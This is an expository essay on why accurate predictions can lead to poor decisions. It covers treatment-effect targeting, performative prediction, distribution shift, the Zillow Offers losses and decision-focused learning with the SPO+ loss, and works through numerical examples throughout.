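Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested this question on more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The colleges texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then used the results to estimate the effect of reminding only some of the students. Choosing those least likely to apply,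 who might seem to need a reminder most, did very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying. In one year, reminding half of the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. One reason may be that some of the students least likely to apply were no longer enrolled, and the reminders had less effect on them.

Athey and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of a real customer retention programme, in which targeting by predicted risk did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect. Sharma and Wilder (2024), however, found a different pattern in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, which examined five randomised trials covering cash grants in India, job training, class sizes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.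 In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the benefit varied a great deal among people with the same risk.

A planner may also have a moral reason to target by need, which is to help the worst-off even if others would gain more. The strength of that reason depends on how much extra weight the planner gives to the worst-off. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and found that choosing recipients only by deprivation was unattractive by standard measures of welfare, unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

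### When past decisions shape the data

A model trained on past cases predicts what happens under past practice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

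Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors on the project thought that these patients also noticed breathing problems earlier and sought help sooner. A hospital that followed the model would have sent asthma patients home, removing the care that made their risk low. Testing the model on patients held back from training would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

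The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

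Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients to fit a more accurate model that people can still read. It again rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspect the explanation is the same. A doctor can delete or redraw such a term, but only after noticing that it looks wrong. Any corrected value then depends on medical judgement, because the data contain little information about what happens to asthma patients who stay at home.

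An optimiser can turn the same mistake into an extreme decision. Suppose a hotel with 150 rooms charges £200 on busy nights and sells 90 rooms, and charges £100 on quiet nights and sells 50. A straight line through these figures fits them perfectly:

rooms sold = 10 + 0.4 × price.

The line rises because the manager charged more when demand was high. An optimiser that treats the line as the effect of price will choose the highest price allowed. At £300, the line predicts sales of 130 rooms. But if each extra £10 actually loses three bookings, the hotel will sell 60 rooms at that price on a busy night and none on a quiet one.

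Telling the model which nights are busy doesn't solve the problem, because the hotel has only ever charged one price on each kind of night. To solve it, the hotel has to vary the price for reasons unrelated to demand. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) finds that predictive methods can often lead to good decisions even though they solve the wrong problem in cases like this. It also proposes a statistical test of whether a decision reached this way is the best one.

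### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's predictions can appear to improve even when using it harms patients, so a hospital that watches for failing predictions might not notice the harm. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital doesn't treat them, even though these tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

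Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat all of them.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Model's prediction | New policy | Survival under the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | Treat | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | Don't treat | 30% |

The model correctly learns the survival rates of 70% and 50% from past patients, all of whom received radiotherapy. The hospital then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who gain nothing from it. Survival in the other group falls to 30%, so 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because it already ranked that group lower and the survival gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 40.

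A useful model can also become less accurate once doctors act on it. Suppose two equally large groups have heart-attack risks of 10% and 30%, and nobody is taking a preventive drug. A model identifies the second group, doctors give it the drug, and its risk falls to 15%. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

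Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. In the radiotherapy example calibration does worsen, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. But it would also worsen if the new policy had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if the new decisions make no difference to outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

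These results concern a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared under ordinary conditions, without unusually large treatment effects. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also suggest building models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment.

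### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted how likely its pupils are to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, and labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools help the high-risk pupils first, but lets the schools decide what kind of help to give.

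In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked predictions of on-time graduation for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group, and the AUC was 0.80. The ranking was less reliable between racial groups. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, the predicted rate was about 35% for White pupils and close to 60% for non-White pupils, so a school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have reached the White pupils first.

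To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A pupil was labelled high risk if their predicted probability of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below this cut-off were almost identical, but only those below it had the high-risk label. If the label led to useful help, pupils just below the cut-off should have graduated at a higher rate than those just above it.

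The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. A 5-point gain would be substantial, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, and the effect on those at much greater risk could differ. Perdomo and colleagues also describe an earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 schools. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but changed no other measured outcome.

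They say this is because finding pupils at risk was never the main difficulty. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. A model that used only information about schools and districts did almost as well as one that also used individual features. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those rated most at risk by the model with individual features. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by 5 points in both groups, it will produce the same number of additional graduates in each. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools is also a more practical way to improve graduation, and it allows measures such as smaller classes that can't be given to one pupil at a time.

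This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. The researchers found no clear sign of differences between groups of pupils, but their interval was so wide that they could easily have missed some. Targeting schools would also overlook struggling pupils in good schools. The finding that Wisconsin lacks effective help more than it lacks predictions doesn't depend on both groups benefiting equally, although schools may also have needed more guidance on how to act on the labels.

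### Should predictions decide how to treat people?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that such failures are typical. They define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. This is narrower than predict-then-optimise, since it excludes route planning and stock control. They make seven objections:

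- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The model predicts something measurable, such as arrests, instead of what matters, such as crimes.
- The training data differ from the cases the system meets in use.
- Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.
- Error rates differ between social groups.
- People can't effectively challenge a decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

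Predicting an outcome does not tell you whether an action will change it. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because they plan to move to another city, in which case tutoring will not help. A decision can also cause the outcome the model predicted, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower default.

"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight important systems, including ones for bail, child protection, hiring and credit, chosen from a review of 387 papers, articles and web pages. It reports at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in every case. It concludes that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, whereas at present critics have to prove harm. Some of the evidence is thin. For a life-insurance system, the evidence for all seven objections is only partial, meaning it comes from similar systems or from the critics'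 own reasoning. The paper attributes such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on developers.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a good prediction is sometimes the main thing a decision-maker lacks. Their example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. In their data, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth of patients ranked riskiest by a model based on earlier insurance claims, about 24% died in that period. They estimate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients of average risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived.

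Wang and colleagues object that nearly four patients would lose an operation for each futile one avoided, and that the calculation assumes patients benefit equally if they have the same risk of death. The first objection leaves out the patients who would receive the operations instead. The second is harder to answer. Kleinberg and colleagues used signs of joint trouble, such as doctor's visits and physiotherapy, to check whether the riskiest patients might have had more to gain, and found no significant difference. But these measures are indirect, and the replacement patients may have had good reasons for not having surgery.

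Bail is closer to an umbrella problem. Detaining defendants before trial largely prevents them from committing crimes outside jail during that time, so detention reduces crime by roughly the risk they would pose if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime while also lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. Judges appeared to treat irrelevant details as informative. But if detention affects what people do after their release, predicted risk doesn't capture its full effect. A court that considers only detention may also overlook cheaper measures. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates makes them more likely to appear.

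Much of this dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions. Kleinberg and colleagues take the action as given and ask who should receive it, which a prediction can sometimes answer. Wang and colleagues ask which action is best, and answering that always requires knowing what effects the actions have. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education each bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They treat this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use. Their result counts against a general presumption that such systems fail, but a developer who claims that a system improves people's lives should still have to show its effect, because accuracy alone doesn't establish it.

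### Estimating the effect of an action

The direct remedy is to estimate the treatment effect, meaning the difference an action makes to the outcome. For people with features x, the average effect is

τ(x) = average of y(1) − y(0),

where y(1) is a person's outcome with the action and y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that in typical problems of allocating help, the right thing to estimate is what would happen under a given action, not what will actually happen. For the asthma patients, this would be their risk if they stayed at home.

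In a randomised trial, chance determines who receives the action, so the two groups are alike on average and the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect. With ordinary records, the analyst has to account for everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, intensive care, for example, may appear to cause deaths because the sickest patients receive it.

Effects are harder to estimate than risks, even with a trial, because they are usually smaller and each estimate combines the errors of two averages. Athey and colleagues first used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits people into similar groups and compares those who received the action with those who didn't. Its estimates were noisy, although targeting with them still beat choosing students at random. A simpler model did substantially better. It predicted each student's chance of applying without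 a reminder, then assumed that the reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a chance of 10% rises to 14%, 50% to 60% and 90% to 93%, so students in the middle gain most. The model worked because this assumption suited the data, and it could fail where the assumption doesn't hold.

In the five trials that Sharma and Wilder studied, targeting by effect was clearly better than targeting by risk when the effect estimates were accurate. This was usually true even if the planner gave extra weight to people at high risk. But to get estimates that accurate, Sharma and Wilder had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no real planner can do. In most of the trials, the available features were not enough to predict who would benefit.

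An optimiser can also select actions because their effects are overestimated, as it can with any other prediction. Suppose the phone company tests its offer on ten groups of customers, making the offer to 110 people in each group and withholding it from another 110. The offer reduces the share who leave from 30% to 25% in every group. Each estimated effect has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of the ten estimates will be about 14 points on average. The company will then expect every 1,000 offers to that group to keep 140 extra customers, but they will keep only 50. A larger trial or shrinkage would reduce this error.

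Neither would correct a bias in ordinary records. Suppose staff in one region offered discounts mainly to customers who had already decided to stay. The discount will seem very effective there, and a company that ranks regions by estimated effect will put that region first. More records of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Sharma and Wilder are more optimistic about biased data. They simulated bias by deleting the treated people who had benefited most and the untreated people who would have benefited least. Even when they deleted many people, targeting by the biased estimates often beat targeting by risk, provided the effects had been easy to estimate before the deletions. But they applied the same deletion rule throughout each trial, which may disturb the ranking less than a bias that affects only some groups.

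## What if the world changes after training, or reacts to the decisions?

Even a model that estimates every effect correctly describes the period its training data came from. Conditions can change afterwards for reasons unrelated to the model, or because people respond to its predictions. (The optimiser's own search for unusual options also causes a shift, but that happens even in an unchanging world.)

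### A change in the cases or in the relationship

Suppose a delivery firm's average trip gets longer, from 24 minutes to 32. Two different changes could explain this.

| | City trips | Suburban trips | Average trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 80% of trips, 20 minutes each | 20% of trips, 40 minutes each | 24 minutes |
| The firm wins suburban customers | 40% of trips, 20 minutes each | 60% of trips, 40 minutes each | 32 minutes |
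| A bridge in the city closes | 80% of trips, 30 minutes each | 20% of trips, 40 minutes each | 32 minutes |

New customers change the mix of cases. A model that predicts 20 minutes for a city trip and 40 for a suburban one is still right about every trip. The bridge closure changes the relationship between features and outcome, so the same model now predicts 10 minutes too few for every city trip. Comparing forecasts with actual times in each area can distinguish the two changes, while the overall average trip time can't.

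A change in the mix of cases does cause harm if the model is misspecified. In Liu's example, which uses a straight line to choose between two routes, the choice is wrong when the feature x is between about 1 and 4. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 8, about 38% of decisions are wrong. If future cases are all between 0 and 4, the share rises to about 75%, even though the model and the roads haven't changed.

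### Which shifts change the best decision?

Analysts often look for a shift by measuring the distance between old and new data. A common measure is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, the average distance the old values would have to move to match the new ones. Liu calls such measures "decision blind" because a large shift may leave the best action unchanged, while a small one may reverse it. Suppose a driver again faces two routes with costs of 10 and 12, and keeps choosing Route 1.

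| Change | New costs | Size of the shift | Best route | Regret of staying on Route 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadworks on Route 2 | 10 and 62 | 50 | Route 1 | 0 |
| All costs double | 20 and 24 | 15.6 | Route 1 | 0 |
| Slight changes on both | 11.1 and 10.9 | 1.6 | Route 2 | 0.2 |

An alarm triggered by the size of the shift would go off for the first two changes and might miss the third, but the loss from the third is only 0.2 a trip. In a linear problem, a small shift in average costs can reverse the decision but can't cause large regret, for the same reason that a small prediction error can't. A small shift matters mainly when the firm repeats the decision thousands of times or the reward depends on a threshold.

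A better alarm would use the distance from the predicted costs to the nearest point where the best action changes. For predicted costs of 10 and 12, that distance is 1.41. Liu uses it to decide where to collect data, because more data can't change the decision if the forecast's margin of error is smaller than the distance. The same test works for monitoring. If recent trips put the true average costs within 0.5 of the forecast, the planner can leave the route alone, but if they could be 2 away, the route is worth checking. For a stock order, the shop can watch the percentile of demand it orders up to. Liu describes three types of customer with very different demand patterns but the same 70th percentile, 10 units. If the shop needs to cover the 70th percentile, the best order is 10 units for all three.

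Liu also describes a distance between distributions that measures regret instead of how far the data has moved. It pairs old cases with new ones and averages the regret from using one case's best action in the other. The "optimistic" version uses the pairing with the lowest average. Its estimation error doesn't depend on the number of unknown costs. With a classical distance and ten unknown costs, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as much data.

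The optimistic version can miss a change in the relationship between the features and the costs. Suppose Route 1 costs 10 on dry days and 12 on wet ones, Route 2 costs 12 on dry days and 10 on wet ones, and half of all days are wet. If the two routes swap costs, the overall distribution of costs stays the same, so the optimistic distance is zero. But a driver who still follows the old weather rule chooses the worse route every day, with a regret of 2. To detect the change, the planner would have to compare the old and new costs separately for wet and dry days.

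### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. On Zillow's earnings call of 2 November 2021, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business needed accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead. Zillow aimed to be a "market maker" that didn't bet on prices, and to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

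Zillow already had an algorithm, the Zestimate, that estimates what a home is worth today. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. A court *Order* (2022) recounts that Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets in February 2021. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the federal court for the Western District of Washington summarised the account of investors who sued Zillow. They said that offers originally came from an algorithm with input from pricing analysts, and that managers later added up to 7% under a programme called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster.

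In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its inventory of homes grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion in September, according to Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2*. The company wrote down that inventory by $304 million because it had paid more for the homes than it now expected to get back, according to its closure statement (2021). It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, closed Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. For the whole year, the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax, including $408 million in write-downs.

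### Why did Zillow pay too much?

The best-supported explanation for Zillow Offers' losses is forecast error in a changing market, made more expensive by a decision to buy faster. Zillow Offers went from a return of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the earnings call that forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of the year, and that growth then slowed sharply. Zillow could lose money even while prices rose. If it bought a home for $400,000 expecting prices to rise 8% before resale, and they rose only 2%, the home would sell for $24,000 less than expected.

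The errors went in both directions. After the closure, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling homes faster and at better returns than it had projected. The year's write-downs were also well below the $544 million to $569 million implied by the November figures, so those forecasts seem to have been too pessimistic.

Parker also said that Zillow had decided to expand after a good first quarter. According to Midpage's summary of *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, the investors allege that Zillow raised its offers by 4% to 8%, about the same size as the expected loss. If that is true, managers chose to make much of the overpayment, though the algorithm may have prompted their choice. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors' complaint alleges that Zillow missed its buying targets in June because the algorithm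 underestimated price growth. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the case for $212.5 million, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*, so the allegations will not be tested at trial if the court approves the settlement.

Another explanation is that sellers mainly accepted offers that were too high. Barton said only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offer. Suppose errors in the offers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%, and sellers know exactly what their homes are worth. If they accept only the most generous tenth of offers, Zillow overpays by about 7% on average for the homes it buys, even though the average error across all its offers is zero. Real sellers don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and some will take a lower price for a quick and certain sale.

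Sellers were presumably also more likely to accept Zillow's offers when they were too high in the second quarter, when Zillow made money, so this selection can't explain the swing on its own. It could have made the swing worse, because a buyer gets more homes when all its offers are too high. If offers are 5% too low in one quarter and attract 1,000 sellers, then 5% too high in the next and attract 3,000, the average overpayment is 2.5%, although the average forecast error over the two quarters is zero. A direct test would compare later sale prices for homes whose owners accepted offers and homes whose owners refused them, but Zillow's closure statement doesn't include this comparison.

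Limits on renovation capacity were a real but secondary problem. Zillow blamed them for third-quarter home revenue of $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion it had expected. It had already stopped signing new purchases in October because of the backlog, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Zillow also held homes for longer because of the delays, which left more time for prices to move. But most of the loss it forecast for the fourth quarter was on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own, so a renovation backlog could not yet have delayed them.

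Barton thought Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business had to become much larger to be reliably profitable, and at 10 or 20 times the size, another error like this one could have threatened the whole company.

### Predictions that change what they predict

House price growth would probably have slowed in 2021 whatever Zillow forecast. In other cases the forecast itself changes the outcome, as when a lender charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and the high rate then causes one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Sometimes the effect is intended. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of schools that help pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating.

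Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. The actual delay in minutes is

delay = 10 − 0.5 × forecast.

Each week the app retrains by making the latest delay its next forecast. From a first forecast of 0, the next four are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10/1.5, or about 6.67. At that point the forecast and the delay are equal, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning the model is the best one for the data it produces.

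If drivers react more strongly and the factor is 1.5 instead of 0.5, there is still a stable point at 4, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it. The successive forecasts are 10, −5, 17.5 and −16.25. Since a real delay can't be negative, the app would alternate between forecasting a 10-minute delay on an empty road and no delay on a crowded one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. Let ε be the most that the data can move, in earth mover's distance, when the model's parameters move by one unit. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

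ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the traffic forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. A factor of 0.5 halves the distance each week, while a factor of 1.5 increases it by half. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions doesn't hold.

### A stable model may not be the best one

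Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable point from an optimal point, where the model has the lowest error on the data it produces. One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to songs. Suppose 60% of listeners would like one song and 40% another, but prominent songs attract more fans. Each percentage point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.3 points to the song's popularity, and each point below subtracts 0.3.

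| | Forecast for the first song | Actual share who like it | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable point | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal point | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The second song mirrors the first. The optimal model exaggerates both forecasts, which makes listeners' tastes more predictable and so lowers the error. Retraining would undo the exaggeration, moving the first song's forecast from 75% to 67.5% and then gradually to 64.3%.

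The two points are close together if the reaction is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When the reaction is stronger, retraining can converge to the point with the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes such a case, with ε between γ/2β and γ/β.

Both points are defined by prediction error, so neither is necessarily best for the decision. For example, a city that only wanted to clear the road could announce a 20-minute delay and have no delay, as long as drivers believed the announcement.

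### Where retraining fails

Retraining is usually the right response to a lasting change that shows up quickly in new data, such as a closed bridge. It works less well when outcomes arrive late. Zillow had to wait months to learn a home's resale price, and a model retrained on spring sales would have reflected the spring's rapid price growth just as it was ending.

Retraining can also make a harmful policy permanent. In the earlier radiotherapy example, a model retrained on the new records would predict the untreated patients' lower survival rate, so the hospital would go on withholding treatment. The model would be stable and perfectly calibrated even though the extra deaths continued.

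A stable point may not exist if a small change in the forecast triggers a different action. Suppose pupils pass only with extra help, and a school gives help whenever the predicted chance of passing is below 50%. Pupils with low forecasts then pass and those with high forecasts fail, so each round of retraining reverses the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that switching randomly among several models avoids this problem. If the models come from a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture is approximately stable however people react. In the school example, the forecasts would stay just above and below 50%, which stops the large swings but still leaves some pupils without the help they need.

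Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin's schools as a real example of such a jump in outcomes at a cut-off. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the confidence interval for the effect of the state's high-risk label includes zero.

Smaller steps can also prevent swings. If the traffic app with a factor of 1.5 forecasts the average of all past delays instead of the latest one, and negative delays count as zero, its forecasts after the initial 0 are 10, 5, 4.17 and 4.06, approaching the stable point of 4. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related method that uses results from several earlier rounds of training to improve convergence.

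### Reweighting past data

Reweighting gives each past case a weight equal to its type's share of future cases divided by that type's share of past cases. For the delivery firm with new suburban customers, the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for city trips and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for suburban ones. This corrects the mix but makes the estimates noisier, because they rely heavily on a few records. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 past trips, it gives 1,000²/2,000, or 500.

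Reweighting would not help if the firm had never made a suburban trip, because its data would contain no suburban trips to reweight. It also would not help after the bridge closed, because past city trips took 20 minutes on average and the new ones take 30.

Giving recent cases more weight can help when a relationship has changed, as Szabłowski did for retail demand. But it leaves less data to average out the noise, and in a market that turns suddenly, even the most recent cases may be out of date. When people react to the forecasts, it can also bring back the swings, which stopped in the traffic app example only because the app gave old delays as much weight as new ones. So a planner needs to know whether the change came from outside or from people reacting to the forecasts before deciding how much extra weight to give recent cases.

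### Monitoring regret

Tracking regret instead of accuracy avoids false alarms about shifts that don't affect the decision. But calculating regret requires knowing how the other actions would have turned out. A shop that records all demand can work this out, but a driver sees only the delay on the road taken. Zillow could measure its loss on every home it bought and sold, but not the profit it missed on homes whose owners refused its offers. Some regret is normal, because nobody can predict each day's traffic exactly. The planner therefore has to look for a rise above the usual level.

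The results of decisions can also arrive too late to warn of a problem. Zillow's return of 5.76% in the second quarter came from homes it had bought earlier, before prices rose faster than it had forecast. The system would therefore have looked successful by its results just before the heaviest losses. Comparing forecasts with the newest sale prices in each area would have given an earlier warning, although this measures accuracy rather than regret.

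When people react to decisions, regret calculated from past outcomes can mislead, even if the outcome of every option is known. Suppose a navigation app sent drivers down one road yesterday, and another road was 5 minutes faster. If the app sends everyone to the faster road today, the extra traffic may erase that advantage. To find out whether it does, the planner has to vary the forecasts or the actions and observe how drivers respond.

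Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that randomly assigns different predictions to different groups and checks whether their outcomes differ by more than chance. They applied it to Open Bandits, a public dataset of logged recommendations, and found in their experiments that weak effects can be impossible to detect with the number of trials available. By the standard sample-size formula, a test needs about 900 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 80% to 85%, and about 25,000 to detect a rise to 81%. The traffic app would have to randomise by day, because all the drivers on a road share the same delay.

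Evidence from deployed systems is otherwise scarce. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated how applicants would change their behaviour to get a better score. Each organisation would have to measure for itself whether real reactions are weak enough for retraining to converge.

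## Does training the model for the decision solve the problem?

Retraining keeps a model up to date but usually minimises the same prediction error, so the errors may still fall where they do the most harm. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to lower regret. This can improve decisions a great deal when the model is misspecified, but ordinary training often does as well or better when the model can match the true relationship.

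### How the training works

A model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the slope and height of a straight line. Ordinary training makes predictions for past cases, measures the squared error and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent.

Decision-focused learning adds the optimiser to this loop. For each past case, the model predicts the costs and the optimiser picks the best action under those predictions. The program then uses the true costs to calculate the action's regret, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that regret.

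Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the difference with 20 past cases and two roads whose costs are curved functions of one feature. The planner fits a straight line to each road's costs and takes the road with the lower predicted cost, so the choice depends only on where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross far from the right point. The lines trained on regret fit the data very poorly, but they cross where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9, so they pick the cheaper road in all 20 cases. Many other pairs of lines would do the same, so Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the training objective to get more realistic ones.

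### Why gradient descent can't use regret directly

By the chain rule, a parameter's effect on regret is the product of its effect on the forecast, the forecast's effect on the action, and the action's effect on regret. In a linear problem, the forecast's effect on the action is almost always zero, because a small change keeps the forecast within the cone of forecasts that lead to the same action.

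Model A forecast costs of 11.2 and 10.8 for two routes whose true costs are 10 and 12. If either forecast moves by 0.1, the optimiser still chooses Route 2 and the regret stays at 2. The gradient of the regret is therefore zero, so training would stop at a model that makes the wrong choice. The gradient doesn't exist at the boundary between the cones, where regret jumps.

Ties cause another problem. If a model predicts a cost of zero for every road, all routes look equally good. A program that assumes the planner picks the route that is actually best will then record no regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore calculate regret using the worst of the tied actions.

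Some methods don't need gradients. Mandi and colleagues describe decision trees that choose their splits by regret, and a method that finds the linear model with the lowest regret on the training data by solving one large optimisation problem. But most research uses neural networks, which need a gradient, so researchers replace regret with a smoother substitute.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas call regret the "Smart Predict-then-Optimize" (SPO) loss, and their replacement for it SPO+. With y for the true costs, ŷ for the forecast and a(·) for the best action under given costs, it is

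SPO+ = max over all allowed a of (y − 2ŷ)·a + 2ŷ·a(y) − y·a(y).

To derive it, start from regret and add and subtract 2ŷ·a(ŷ):

regret = (y − 2ŷ)·a(ŷ) + 2ŷ·a(ŷ) − y·a(y).

Replacing a(ŷ) in the first term with the action that maximises that term cannot lower it. Replacing a(ŷ) with a(y) in the second term cannot lower that term either, because a(ŷ) has the lowest predicted cost. SPO+ is therefore never lower than regret. It is also convex (bowl-shaped) in the forecast, so gradient descent on the forecasts can't get stuck in a local dip. The same is true of the model's parameters if the model is linear.

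Let D be the forecast for Route 2 minus the forecast for Route 1. The true difference is 2, so the formula reduces to the larger of 0 and 2 − 2D.

| Forecasts | D | Regret | SPO+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.2 and 10.8 (Model A) | −0.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10.8 and 11.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10.4 and 11.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 (Model B) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls steadily as D rises, and reaches zero once the forecast difference is at least half the true one. The forecasts in the second row lead to the right route, but SPO+ still penalises them because the margin is small. SPO+ would not change Model B's forecasts, whereas squared error would push both up.

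The direction of adjustment comes from one extra run of the optimiser:

gradient = 2 × [a(y) − a(2ŷ − y)].

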